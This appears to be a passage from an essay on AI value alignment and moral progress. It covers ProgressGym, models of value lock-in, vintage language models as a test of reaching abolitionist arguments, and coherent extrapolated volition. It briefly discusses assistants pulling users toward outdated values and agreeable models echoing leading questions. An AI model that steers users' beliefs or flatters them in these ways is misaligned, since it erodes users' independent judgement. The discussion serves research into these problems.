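PG-Predict also treats later values as better, because it gives more credit for matching later centuries. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as neutral about the direction of progress, but it is neutral only in the sense that nobody chose the values in advance. The scoring can't distinguish progress from other change, so if a moral view got worse between the 17th and 18th centuries, a system would earn credit for predicting the worse view and then adopting it.

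### Later work on lock-in

The same lead author's next project left forecasting aside and looked at the danger that had motivated it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model one AI system and *N* − 1 users who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. The AI system learns each user's belief and tells everyone the combined result. Users take this for independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice. If λ₁ is the weight the AI system gives to each user and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI system, the group is certain to miss the truth when

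(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, it is enough for both weights to be above 0.1. The team also looked for such an effect in the WildChat conversations. The variety of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after some new GPT versions came out, but in other cases it rose over time. The mathematical result concerns a quantity with a true value, so it applies to moral questions only if they have true answers or people treat them as though they do.

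Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, ask what happens when a personal assistant learns its user's values while circumstances keep changing. The assistant's record of those values is always slightly out of date, and the assistant pulls the user back towards it. For one user, with circumstances changing at a steady rate, the user's values trail behind by

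(α + λ) / (λ*w*) steps

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its record, and *w* is how fast the user learns from experience. With the paper's default values (α = λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05), the user is 40 steps behind. Without the assistant's pull, the lag would be 20 steps. If the assistant updated its record five times as fast, it would be 24.

This is a good argument for keeping an assistant's picture of its user current, but it uses no historical data, and its conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that assistants pull people towards their past. The target in the model is also whichever values best fit present circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues say this is not an ethical claim, and they accept that resisting social change can be a moral duty. If a society rewarded people for despising a minority, the fastest learners in such a model would start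 despising that minority before others did.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to solving the problem by updating. New preference data or a revised list of principles changes the content of an AI system's values, but the system still treats them as a fixed target to optimise. The paper argues for a system that can revise its moral concepts as it goes. The objection also applies to extrapolative alignment, since ProgressGym uses the same 19 dimensions across eight centuries, so views can move along those dimensions but no new ones can appear.

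In *ProgressGym*, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that new concepts seem to be a major force in moral progress and that extrapolating trends does not explain where such concepts come from. For example, women had long complained of sexual harassment, but the term spread only in the 1970s, and extrapolating from earlier answers about workplace manners would not have produced it. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI systems might instead do moral philosophy, reaching new conclusions by argument.

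### Could a vintage model argue its way to abolition?

A vintage model could help test that suggestion, since it might reach a later moral conclusion by reasoning from what it had read. *Vintage Large Language Models*, a talk by the AI researcher Owain Evans, proposes tests of this kind for forecasts and inventions, but not for moral conclusions. One example is whether a model trained only on texts up to 1600 could work out Newton's laws.

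The case against slavery is an obvious candidate, but a cutoff of 1800 would be too late. Although slavery was still legal across most of the Americas then, abolitionists had already made the argument in full, so a model trained on text up to that year could repeat it without any reasoning of its own. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780, Thomas Clarkson published his essay against the slave trade in 1786, and Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published his life story in 1789.

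An earlier cutoff helps less than one might expect. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest that applied the golden rule to people of every colour. It wasn't printed until 1844, so a corpus sorted by publication date would leave it out. But the English minister Richard Baxter had condemned slave-catching in print by 1673. There is also much less text from that period. The Early English Books Online text in ProgressGym comes to about 7 billion characters, or perhaps 1.7 billion tokens, which is roughly 3% of TypewriterLM's training data.

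No existing vintage model has a cutoff nearly that early. The earliest cutoff among the English models that Luo and colleagues compared is 1875. *Lüshi-1840* has an earlier cutoff, but a model of Classical Chinese would need a different moral question. ProgressGym's early century models can't be used for this test because they were built on Llama 3, whose training data already included the outcome of the argument.

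A more practical design would keep a later cutoff and train models with and without antislavery writing, as Underwood and colleagues suggested for the "New Woman" novels. Removing the tracts alone wouldn't be enough, because defenders of slavery quoted their opponents to answer them, newspapers reported the debates in Parliament, and judges discussed the arguments in freedom suits. Historians would have to list the antislavery works, search other texts for quotations from them, and check by hand the results of any AI classifier they used.

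The team would leave in the materials for the argument, such as the golden rule, writings on natural liberty that Europeans applied to themselves, and merchants' accounts of how many people died on a voyage. A successful model would connect these materials without having seen anyone else do so.

Old collections have a further bias that no cutoff date removes. Evans calls it a "shadow of the future", because which texts people keep depends on what later generations care about. Libraries have had good reason to keep and scan antislavery pamphlets, since the antislavery cause won. A pamphlet against some practice that is still common may have been thrown away. A corpus may therefore contain more hints about which side would win than a reader at the time would have come across.

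### Telling foresight from agreement

By default, a vintage base model repeats its period's prejudices. *Wieszcz-XIX* reports that its smaller Polish model, when prompted with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", produced the stereotype of a Jewish innkeeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger model wrote in the style of a population study and invented contradictory numbers. To pass a test of moral foresight, a model would have to depart from its period's prejudices for a reason it could state.

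It is just as easy to make the opposite error and credit the model with a doubt that came from the question. If someone asks whether it could be wrong to own a person, a model trained to be agreeable may say yes because the question suggests it. The team would need to ask neutral questions, collect many answers to each, and count how often the model raises the objection unprompted.

A test of this would also have to ask the same questions about practices that most people still accept, such as paying wages or keeping dogs, because a model that condemned dog-keeping as readily as slavery would be condemning practices indiscriminately. Eugenics would be a useful control for a model with a cutoff before 1883. If the model reasoned its way to eugenics as easily as to abolition, it would have anticipated a later change in values without showing any moral judgement.

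A model usually needs post-training to reason well, and that is the stage where modern values are most likely to get in. *Time Machine Experiments* lists conditions for drawing conclusions from a vintage model, one of which is that the date limit must hold for the system people use, not only for the base model. It adds that no available model differs from a vintage one only in its cutoff. A modern model would also differ in size and in the quality of its text, so it could not simply act as a control.

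Evans notes that training a model to reason also takes examples of good reasoning. A program can check answers in mathematics, but not moral arguments. A team could use arguments from earlier moral changes as examples, such as those for religious toleration, and keep slavery for the test. That would avoid using a modern AI as the judge, but it would teach the model that arguments for more liberty tend to win.

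People would have to decide in advance what counts as success. Many antislavery writers of the 18th century argued that slavery damaged the minds of enslaved people, in reply to the claim that Black people were naturally inferior. Some writers then used the same point to oppose immediate emancipation. If a model concluded that slavery was wrong but that enslaved people were not ready for freedom, it would agree with some real opponents of slavery but still hold an outdated value.

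A less demanding test doesn't involve conversation. The team could give the base model the opening of the Germantown protest and compare the probabilities it assigns to the real conclusion and to a defence of slavery of similar style and length. This would estimate how surprising the argument was in its time, but it wouldn't establish that the model could have come up with the argument itself.

Nobody appears to have run any of these tests. A failure would mean little while vintage models remain small, because a model that becomes incoherent after a paragraph can't follow an argument to an unwelcome conclusion. A success with good controls would be more informative, as evidence that people of the time already had what they needed to see that slavery was wrong but were unwilling to apply their principles to the people they enslaved.

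### Coherent extrapolated volition

The idealised version of extrapolating values is older than language models. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it as the goal for a very powerful AI system. The system would work out what people would want under better conditions, rather than act on what they currently say they want. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes these as the wishes we would have "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and if we had grown up further together. The system would repeat this prediction for humanity as a whole and act on the wishes that converged.

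ProgressGym's extrapolation extends past trends in opinion to forecast what people will think, even if they come to think it through propaganda or fatigue. Yudkowsky instead proposes working out what people would think if they were better informed and more like the people they hoped to be. Under his proposal, growing support for sterilising the poor would not count if the supporters would have changed their minds on learning more.

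The main objection to a system that acts only on shared wishes is that people's values may not converge. LessWrong lists this along with the enormous difficulty of building such a system. Suppose a father in Chengdu and a daughter in Leeds both learn everything relevant about old age, money and loneliness. He may still think that a child should give up a job to nurse a parent, while she thinks no parent should ask. The system could then act only on their agreement that the parent shouldn't be left alone. Some historical disagreements also survived better information. Fisher, for example, still supported sterilisation.

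According to a note in Yudkowsky's essay, it began to go out of date within two days. He also came to think he had confused a starting procedure for an AI system with a description of a good world to live in.

Researchers could use vintage models to test the convergence claim on a small scale. Before asking the Ranke-4B models about forced sterilisation, they could give every model the same facts that emerged later about heredity and Carrie Buck. If the models' answers moved closer together, missing information would explain part of the original disagreement. But the researchers would have to choose which facts to supply, and a different choice might lead the models to converge on a different answer.
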